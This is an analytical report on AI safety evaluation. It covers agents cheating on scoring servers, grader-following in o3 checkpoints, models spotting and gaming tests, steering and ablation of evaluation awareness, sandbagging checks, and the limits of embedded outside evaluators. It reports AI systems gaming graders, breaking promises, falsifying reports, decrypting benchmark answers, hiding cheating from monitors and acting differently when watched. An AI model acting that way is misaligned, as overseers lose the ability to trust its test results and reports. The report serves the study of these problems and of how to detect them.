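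The agents also tried to cheat, and a monitor based on Opus 4.8 confirmed this in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but a Claude monitor checking Claude agents may have missed other cases.

An earlier study from the same group at Anthropic, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, let agents query a test as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 agents to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. On a scale from 0 (no better than the weak model) to 1 (as good as training on correct labels), two researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods, and the agents reached 0.97. The agents couldn't see the test labels, but a server returned a score for every submission, so they could use the test scores to guide their next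 attempts.

Some of the gain was real. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, though a second worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

### Models that learn to follow the grader

A held-out test can expose a model that has learned particular tests. It is less useful against a model that has learned to work out what any grader rewards, because that model will do the same with a new grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3.

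When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developer. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader and watched whether its behaviour changed. They did this by training the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewards. Stating this in the prompt would not have worked well, because a model may recognise such a statement as a test.

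In early trials this was ambiguous. A model that read that graders like a certain style of code might adopt it because it assumed that users like it too. So the researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and gave them opposite documents. For one copy, the grader preferred style f and another party preferred the alternative. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the other party prefers f).

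A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader over the other party, which was either users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers repeated the experiment for four checkpoints from early to late in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a grader's scores change the model. This required training 36 separate copies of each checkpoint.

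Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training against all three other parties. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, and results were mixed on the other two. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. This is a useful control, because those gaps should also have grown if later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better.

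In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise: grader wants completion | Broke its promise: grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
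| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents. Their main effect was therefore to make it more honest when they described a grader that rewards honesty, even though those same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

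These experiments concern preferences that the model had picked up from documents, not direct orders from a user. The study also gives an example of a direct conflict between a user and the grader, though the researchers chose it because it was striking. The user asked for an odd number, a block of metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a checkpoint from late in training ignored the user's request.

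Some evidence suggests that the method measures what it should. When the researchers trained models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, the method identified the right party in most cases. However, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, supplied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

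The upward trend during training comes from a single run of one model, o3, which is now well behind the best systems. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tasks were mostly short, and the extra training may have changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader. The researchers had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so another developer that found no gap in a new model wouldn't know whether the model was sound or the documents were poor.

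If the tendency does grow in newer models, it will weaken safety tests in general. In the checkpoint example, unsound models passed more often because the developer trained against the suite. Unsound models that follow graders would pass more often even on suites that nobody had trained against.

### Keeping a test out of the loop

The simplest protection is a grader that was not used in training. Suppose the developer has trained against the first suite, so that a checkpoint that passes it has only a 10.5% chance of being sound, and then runs a second suite that fails 80% of unsound checkpoints. Passing the second suite raises the chance to 36%. If the second suite is so similar to the first that 60% of unsound checkpoints pass it, the chance rises only to 16%.

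Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family of models for evaluation and keeping it out of every system under test. A company like Anthropic, which builds mainly on its own models, would probably have to use a rival's model as the grader, and that grader would still share some errors with the models it tests. Dietz and colleagues also advise keeping the grader's identity and instructions secret, but they warn that secrecy gives no protection if a model can guess them. A model that is good at working out what graders reward may well do so.

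A held-out test also becomes less reliable with reuse. If a checkpoint fails, the developer will change something and try again, so the test starts to guide training. With five independent attempts, an unsound model has a 67% chance of passing the second suite at least once. If the developer stops at the first checkpoint that passes, the chance that it is sound is about 15%, instead of 36%. Developers should therefore retire a test set once it has influenced a training decision, and an outsider could hold several sealed sets as replacements.

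Limiting the number of attempts would take less work than writing new tests, but the limit has to be strict. Wen and colleagues found that a cap on submissions suppressed their agents' exploits only when it allowed around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any looser cap, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same exploits.

OpenAI says it hides the chain of thought from graders during training, which protects a different kind of evidence, the model's written reasoning. If graders punish a model for writing that it plans to cheat, it may stop cheating, or it may cheat without writing about it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw the second outcome in 2025 when they heavily penalized a model for such reasoning during training. If graders see only the final output, training is less likely to make the reasoning look innocent, and a monitor that reads the chain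 of thought afterwards acts as a held-out grader.

The o3 study suggests that hiding a model's reasoning from the grader can preserve useful evidence. The late checkpoint often wrote openly that it was choosing what the grader would reward, and a developer can use such a statement to find out why a model behaved well. But a grader that can't see the reasoning will miss some cheating and reward it. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't stop a model from learning to follow graders, which it can do without writing anything down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports that a monitor of the model's internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned a grader.

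## Acting on the model's internals

Nearly every test described so far reaches the evaluated system as text. A system that recognises the text as a test may respond to being tested rather than to the situation the evaluator had in mind. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) gives an example from BrowseComp, a benchmark that measures how well a model finds obscure facts on the web. In some runs, Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

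Evaluators can write more convincing tests, but newer models tend to be better at spotting them. Evaluators with white-box access can instead keep the same test, suppress the model's internal representation of "this is a test", and see whether the model behaves differently.

### How often models recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Opus 5 would sabotage AI safety research, and Anthropic published the results in the model's system card. Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of runs. When the institute asked it to tell real transcripts from synthetic copies, Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. The institute concluded that it could not be confident that good behaviour in its tests represents behaviour in real use.

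A model that is better at spotting tests may mention them less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's earlier comparison of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested, unprompted, in 11.0% of runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3%.

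The newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, Help Net Security reports, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mythos 5.2's white-box score of 43% compares with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had almost no evaluation awareness until early 2026 but came close to US models within a few months.

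Recognition is harmful only if it changes the model's behaviour. Two studies from November 2026 suggest that it can, and in opposite directions.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

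OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the reverse, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real coding sessions. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, even though they wrote that they were being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs and only 5% to 24% of real ones.

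The models' guesses about what the test was measuring seem to have mattered most. Runs succeeded 61% of the time when the model guessed correctly, but only 23% of the time when it thought the test measured resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads), presumably because it treated the warning as an attack. Hsu and Arnesen could match tests to real cases only roughly, and the guesses weren't randomly assigned, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Still, an evaluator can't correct a score by assuming that models simply behave better when they notice a test.

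Unspoken recognition of a test is harder to study because evaluators have no correct answers to check against. Asking a model whether it noticed a test suggests the idea to it, so its reply can't establish whether it noticed during the original run. The prompt's source can't establish this either, because a model can mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, and real users sometimes set tests of their own.

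Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the activations of six open models for signs that the models recognized tests. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. A probe, here a weighted sum of these numbers, separated test questions from real chats better than chance in all six models. A grader then read the models' replies to 1,000 questions from an honesty test. At least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The probe's score hardly predicted which replies showed awareness, and the correlation was always below 0.19.

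That mismatch could arise because the model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so, or because the probe responds to the difference between exam questions and chat, even if the model has no belief about being tested.

### Ways of changing a model

**Steering.** To find a direction linked to "this is a test", an evaluator runs the model on prompts that describe a test and on matched prompts that don't, then subtracts:

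v = (average activations on test prompts) − (average activations on matched prompts).

The evaluator then repeats the safety test while changing the activations at every step:

new activations = old activations − αv,

where α sets the strength. The measurement is the difference in behaviour between steered and ordinary runs. If suppressing v increases misbehaviour, recognising the test may have been restraining the model.

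That conclusion requires a comparison with unrelated directions, because any disturbance can change behaviour. Suppose a coding model makes false claims in 6% of 200 runs, and in 14% of another 200 when the evaluator suppresses v. The rise of 8 points has a margin of error of about 5.8, so it is probably real. But suppose that suppressing three unrelated directions, with 200 runs each, gives rates of 8%, 9% and 11%. The rate with v suppressed is only 4.7 points above the average of these controls, with a margin of error of about 5.3, so the evaluator has little evidence that suppressing v has more effect than suppressing an unrelated direction.

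**Ablation.** Ablation removes whatever the activations contain along a direction v and leaves the rest unchanged. If h is the list of activations and u is v scaled to length one, the new list is h − (h·u)u. Evaluators look for the same kind of change in behaviour as they do with steering.

Evaluators can add random noise to a model's activations or weights, then usually measure its score on a capability test. The noise should normally lower the score. If the score rises instead, the noise may have disrupted sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). A lower score is expected from an honest model, but it doesn't rule out sandbagging.

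To look for sandbagging, an evaluator could fine-tune a copy of the model on a few correct solutions and retest it. If the copy's score rises much more than comparable models' scores do after training on the same examples, that would suggest the model already had the ability.

Anthropic used fine-tuning to test whether Opus 4.8 was hiding information in the wording of its reasoning. It trained one copy of the untuned base model on about 9,000 of Opus 4.8's mathematics transcripts, and another on the same transcripts after Claude Sonnet 4 had reworded the reasoning. If the original wording had carried a useful hidden code, the second copy should have done worse at mathematics, but the two did about equally well. This is fairly good evidence against such a code in mathematics, though it doesn't cover other subjects.

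**Editing the reasoning.** An evaluator can also rewrite a model's chain of thought partway through a run and let the model continue. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives results from doing this to OpenAI's o3. Removing remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

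The experimenters made these edits themselves, so the result is better evidence than comparing runs in which o3 happened to mention a test with runs in which it didn't. But editing the text can't remove a model's recognition of a test if the model never writes it down. The size of the effect also varies between models. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study of open models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers.

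### Suppressing awareness in Opus 4.8

Anthropic built three directions for its steering experiment on Opus 4.8. One came from a single pair of prompts, which described the assistant as either being tested in a simulated conversation or talking with a user. The other two came from larger sets of prompts, one about whether anyone was monitoring the output and the other about agents that behave differently when observed.

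Scores on the directions differed between staged and real work. In the most realistic audits, which imitated real coding sessions by Anthropic's staff, about 30% of transcripts scored no higher than the median real session. The figure would have been about 50% if the scores did not differ. Less realistic audits scored considerably higher.

Anthropic then suppressed each direction in 200 audit scenarios, chosen partly because models often mentioned tests in them. The strength of the suppression was a tenth of the average size of the activations in the model's middle layer. For comparison, Anthropic also suppressed directions built from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

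Suppressing any of the three test directions made Opus 4.8 mention tests less and misbehave moderately more. The increases were largest for cooperation with misuse, unprompted deception, reasoning that didn't match the final answer, and leaving out important information. Power-seeking and self-preservation stayed rare.

The control directions also reduced talk of tests and increased misbehaviour, though by less, except that one of them reduced talk of tests about as much as the real test directions did. Suppression lowered the quality of the output in every case, and one control did so much damage that Anthropic left it out of the quality comparison.

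In the scenarios that changed most, the model's reasoning often identified a problem, but its answer ignored it or left it out. Anthropic tentatively suggests that evaluation awareness may make the model modestly more honest and thorough. But damaging a model's activations might also disconnect its answer from its reasoning, whatever it believed about being tested. The gap between the test directions and the controls favours Anthropic's explanation, but the experiment, which Anthropic ran on an earlier checkpoint, doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much worse Opus 4.8 would behave in real use.

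### Whether these changes are clean interventions

Steering can change more than a model's awareness of being monitored. The prompts that describe monitoring may also make the model more careful in general, so suppressing the direction could remove care along with awareness. If the model then behaves worse, that doesn't necessarily mean it had behaved well only because it thought it was being monitored.

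Steering can also push the activations into combinations that never occur in ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering made Qwen3-32B return empty responses. Damage at lower strengths is harder to notice because the model still writes fluent text. Evaluators can repeat the experiment at several strengths. An effect is more convincing if it appears at strengths that don't make the output worse.

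One way to check such methods is to plant a cause whose effect is already known. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. Three small models then chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When the models explained their choices, two of the three mentioned the expert less than 2% of the time.

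Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models still used the expert's claim internally when they wrote their explanations. He fitted directions in the models' activations that very accurately identified which answer the expert had named. He then erased or swapped the activations along those directions and measured how much the model's prediction of the first word of its explanation changed.

The change had no measurable effect in one model and a negligible effect in another. In the third, the effect was larger, and it exceeded the effect of a random direction of similar shape in all three repetitions. As a further control, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the labels that recorded which answer the expert had named. This direction contained no information about the expert's claim, yet it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The result failed the test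 he had set in advance, which required a control to reproduce clearly less than half of the effect.

Eftekharizadeh also measured how much each edit changed the activations. Suppose they contain 5 units along the real direction and 1 unit along a control direction. Erasing the real component then changes the activations five times as much as erasing the control component, even though both directions have length one. This difference weakened the one result that met his standard, which came from a fourth model. He concludes only that these methods failed to establish that the models used the expert's claim, not that the models ignored it.

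The same scrambling would give Anthropic's experiment a stricter control. The experiment uses sentences about trains to test whether an unrelated direction has the same effect. The stricter control would shuffle which of the original prompts about monitoring count as "monitored" and build a direction from the shuffled groups. The direction built from a single pair of prompts would need more pairs for this to work, because shuffling one pair only reverses the direction or leaves it unchanged.

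A model may also notice the intervention. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were asked whether their activations had been disturbed. Without a disturbance, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest settings, most models answered yes at least 95.9% of the time for added noise and at least 66% for dropout, which sets random activations to zero, though three models did worse. Models may not notice a disturbance unless they are asked about it, as they were here, but an evaluator who uses noise to counter evaluation awareness could give the model a new sign that it is being tested.

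### Models with planted behaviour

Researchers can test these tools on a model organism, a model they trained to have a particular trait. Because they chose the trait, they know what a good tool should find.

To study unspoken evaluation awareness, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most talk of tests from the model's reasoning but kept the sign. The researchers then used the sign to label each run, so they could see when the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it.

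The table gives the share of answers that contained the sign.

| Prompts | No hint | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test | Steered towards "test" | Steered towards "real use" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| Real chats (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% | 62.6% | 37.9% |
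| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.6% |

The sign changed with what the researchers told the model about its situation, so it seems to measure something like a belief about being tested. It worked poorly in tasks with tools, where it rarely appeared even when the prompt described an evaluation.

Steering could change that belief, but it had much less effect when the prompt clearly looked like a test. On the multiple-choice questions, the sign disappeared in only about 9% of runs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. Steering this weak would raise its measured misbehaviour from about 0.1% to 2.8%, and an evaluator might conclude that awareness hardly mattered. A steering experiment that finds no change is therefore weak evidence that awareness doesn't matter, unless the evaluator knows that steering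 stopped the model from recognising the test.

The researchers then tested whether three kinds of tool could predict from the activations whether the sign would appear. The tools were linear probes, the Jacobian Lens (which translates activations into likely words) and Activation Oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). The researchers built all three on the original Qwen model, without information about the sign. Across four sets of prompts, the best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 (guessing gives 0.5). On one set, all three scored close to 0.5.

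If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a tool with an AUROC of 0.72 that wrongly flags 5% of unaware runs will catch only about 20% of aware ones. These results are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of many versions after seeing the scores. The direction that worked best for steering detected awareness no better than guessing, with a median AUROC of 0.49. A direction can therefore change what a model does without being a good measure of what the model would have done without steering.

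This result comes from one model and one training recipe, and the training may have changed the activations enough that tools built on the original model work less well. But the model's recognition of tests was easy to trigger and depended on obvious signs such as answer formats. If a tool misses it here, not finding it in a stronger model is weak evidence that the stronger model is unaware of being tested.

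### Why planted behaviours give limited assurance

Success in such exercises is only weak evidence that a tool would find traits nobody has discovered. Researchers can plant only behaviours they have thought of, and a behaviour planted through a short burst of extra training may leave a clearer trace than one that developed throughout ordinary training. Researchers also cannot draw a random sample of undetected natural traits, so they cannot measure how often a tool would catch them.

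Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden dangerous trait, and a tool that never gives false alarms finds nothing. If the tool catches natural traits as often as it catches planted ones, say 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1.1%. If it catches only 30% of natural traits, the chance falls only to about 7.2%. A developer can't determine which figure applies from the exercise with planted traits.

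Capability tests have a similar weakness when a developer uses them to argue that a model isn't skilled enough to hide a trait. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that the model completed a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious in about 4% to 5% of attempts. Anthropic treats such tests as indicators of whether a model could undermine the alignment assessment. But a model can hide a trait by behaving well whenever a situation looks like a test, which is probably easier than sabotage under observation. A model that wanted to hide a trait might also do badly on the capability test on purpose.

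The best reply is that planted traits can rule out bad tools even if they can't certify good ones, and that developers can also test tools on faults that nobody planted. Anthropic found one when it asked Opus 4.8 to describe an image that wasn't there. The model invented a description and never mentioned in its reasoning that the image was missing, but an internal feature linked to missing attachments became active. People could confirm the fault because there was no image.

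Evaluators could collect several hundred natural faults that people had found by other means and measure how many a tool catches. That would be much better evidence than planted faults alone, but it wouldn't cover the faults that people can't find without the tool, which are the ones evaluators most need it for.

### When a model reads the activations

A probe involves only simple arithmetic, which an outsider can repeat, but it detects only what its builder chose to look for. Anthropic also uses a natural language autoencoder, a model trained to translate activations into short descriptions. The descriptions can reveal things nobody thought to look for, but they may be wrong.

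For Opus 5, a Claude-based investigator used these translations to look for differences between the model's internal state and its stated reasoning. It mainly examined early-checkpoint transcripts that other monitors had already flagged. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the result. Anthropic published common themes and examples but no rates.

In one example, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that it might count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The translations at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned a grader. The final report contained the double-counted total but did not mention the overlap. The text shows the error and the broken promise, but only the translation supports the claim about the motive.

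Anthropic's estimate that Opus 4.8 had unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5% of training episodes also depends on a chain of models. Anthropic took activations from 50 random tokens in each episode, translated them, and had a Claude-based classifier decide whether each translation was about a grader. If one positive decision is enough to flag an episode, a classifier that wrongly flags one in 1,000 translations will flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, of episodes without any such awareness. Anthropic suggests that the true rate could also be higher, because it sampled so few tokens, and it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. Running the same classifier on translations from text where thoughts of a grader would make no sense would help show how much of the 5% is error.

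Using models from one family at every stage also brings back the problem of shared blind spots. The translations are most useful as suggestions about where to look, which people can then check against the transcript or test by changing the relevant activations.

### Apollo's case for white-box access

An outsider who can only send prompts and read replies cannot run most of these experiments. Apollo Research argues that evaluators should now assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects every result obtained that way. It cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, which found spoken awareness in 0.8% of cases and unspoken awareness in 6.5%.

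Apollo asks for access to the unedited chain of thought, the activations, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. When a developer steers a model to reduce its awareness that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent tool. It thinks they should get every kind of access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show it is unnecessary. It suggests that isolated testing environments could protect the developer's secrets.

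Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from such access. Its claim that activations are harder to disguise through training than text is plausible, but results published six months later by Donnelly and colleagues suggest that current tools can't detect unspoken awareness reliably enough for outsiders to depend on them. The case for letting outsiders change the model is stronger, because an outside evaluator with access to the activations could have repeated the Opus 4.8 experiment with scrambled labels and at several strengths.

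What an outsider can check also depends on the form of access. If a developer supplies a version of the model with its awareness of being tested suppressed, the outsider relies on the developer's choice of direction, including any mistake in it. An outsider who can read and change the activations can build a separate direction from different prompts and check whether both directions give the same result.

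## How independent the human evaluators are

An outsider can repeat a developer's steering experiment only if the developer lets them in and allows them to change the model's activations. In 2026 a few developers began to let evaluators from other organisations work in their offices, on terms that each developer negotiates. Working for a different organisation is therefore only part of an evaluator's independence. The rest depends on six things that people can check:

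- who pays for the work
- who picks the evaluator's staff
- who chooses the models and data that the evaluator examines
- who may change the system under test
- who controls what the evaluator publishes
- whose tools do the analysis.

Independence in one respect doesn't make up for the lack of it in another. Suppose a fault appears in 2% of a system's runs. An evaluator who reads 150 runs drawn at random has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the developer picks the 150 runs, the evaluator may never see the fault, even if they take no money from the developer.

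Money can also influence an evaluator who hopes for more work. Apollo Research recuses any staff member who has a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating. This deals with personal conflicts, but Apollo itself still gains if a developer invites it back. Even an unpaid evaluator has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer, which can refuse access next time.

It is easy to overlook whose tools the evaluators use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks outsiders who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and gives them guidance on getting the best performance from its models. For dangerous capabilities, this probably works against OpenAI's interest in a low score, since a better harness tends to raise the score. The playbook leaves open how the harness affects tests of misalignment.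 The developer's own harness is more of a worry in those tests, because the developer may have trained the model to behave well in it.

Evaluators also need tools because they have little time. If the six people on Apollo's new team at OpenAI work full time for four months, they will have about 4,000 hours, enough to read about 8,000 transcripts at half an hour each if they do nothing else. For comparison, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. Embedded evaluators will therefore probably delegate much of the reading to AI agents, as the Hugging Face investigators did. If the developer supplies those agents, the analysis depends on the same family of models that the evaluators came to examine.

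### The self-review threat in auditing

The *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*, published by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, describes a "self-review threat". This is the risk that accountants won't properly evaluate an earlier judgement or piece of work when they have to rely on it in their current work. The earlier work may be their own or that of a colleague in the same firm.

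The code generally requires accountants to remove the threat, reduce it to an acceptable level or turn down the work. The rule is stricter for auditors of listed companies and other "public interest entities", whose firms may not provide the client with any other service that might create a self-review threat to the audit.

A Claude model that assesses another Claude model resembles an accountant who reviews a colleague's work. Human evaluators can also face threats to their independence. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. If Goodfire later evaluated one of those models, it would partly be judging its own work.

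Apollo has a milder version of this problem. It worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming, which is when a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine their developer. Apollo tested the earlier methods rather than taking OpenAI's word for them, but a bad result now could still mean that it missed something then.

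AI evaluators differ from financial auditors in several ways, most of which leave the evaluators in a weaker position. Companies pay both, but the law often gives auditors powers that no client can negotiate away. In the United Kingdom, for example, the Companies Act 2006 gives auditors access to a company's books at all times and lets them require explanations from its employees. An embedded evaluator usually has only the powers that the contract grants. Auditors also work to established accounting standards, while there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is deceptive. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a ledger doesn't change when an auditor reads it.

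A strict ban on earlier involvement would also do more harm in AI. Few people outside the developers have experience with their internal systems, and many of those who do gained it by working with the developers. Excluding them all would leave the evaluations to people who know less about what to look for. A more practical safeguard, which accountants also use, would be to have people who had no part in the earlier work give the verdict.

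### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the agreements' main terms, with dashes for those that are unclear.

| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control measures | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Model internals during training runs |
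| Pay | – | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | – |
| People | OpenAI picks the employees Apollo may talk to | – | OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff | – |
| Models and data | Agreed claims, models and periods | One selected run, within agreed access | A handful of models and selected evaluations | "Deep access", not defined |
| Tests and tools | Can query checkpoints from during training | Designs its own searches and experiments | Can use some of its own tools and tests | Uses its own analysis platform |
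| Publication | Two reports, with redactions | Findings, with redactions | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff stay for six weeks, starting in early December. They can read the models' unedited chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

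Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If OpenAI's tests for deception worked well on four released models but missed most of the deception in the internal one, the public report could describe only the four good results. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the complete version, but outsiders couldn't act on the finding.

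Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest employees to interview, and that OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. The article adds that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it looks bad. That promise is valuable, but Apollo will find it hard to enforce, because an evaluator who can't see a document can't easily tell whether the company withheld it for a good reason.

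Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches the team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits the conclusions.

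Requiring confirmation of what employees say is reasonable, since an employee can be wrong. Telling the company who wants to talk is harder to justify, because the employees with the most useful criticism may be the least willing to have their employer informed. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Mowshowitz describes the reason as alleged improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Other employees may now be more cautious, whether or not the company had good grounds.

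METR has the most freedom to decide what to look for. Within one very large training run, it can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to let METR assess its monitoring systems, but the two organisations haven't settled the scope.

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that its own researchers are the "primary audience" for the work. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites The Information's report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its involvement shouldn't count as an independent check on them.

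### The pledge of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI as well. The November agreements fall short of that. Transluce, for example, writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

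Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to employees shows evaluators what they have overlooked. She believed only two of the four evaluators could really do so, although OpenAI says Transluce has access to researchers who can provide context.

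Tomek Korbak, one of the fired researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators in the Hugging Face case. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak has inside knowledge of how such work runs, but he also has a dispute with the company. Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on much of what the evaluators examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

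Probably the most important criticism is Mowshowitz's, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers this the main job of an embedded evaluator. Transluce could find that OpenAI's evaluations are excellent without learning whether anyone takes notice of a bad result. He still thinks the projects are worthwhile and the partners credible, and he points out that nobody forced OpenAI to host them.

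OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. The point about standards is fair, but it doesn't explain the gap between the pledge and the agreements, because a company doesn't need industry standards to give an evaluator access to Slack.

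The next agreement will give some indication of whether this is a first step or a retreat. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027, with more models and information on how evaluation results affect release decisions. If that agreement includes internal-only models in the public report and lets Transluce talk freely to employees, OpenAI's account will look much more convincing.

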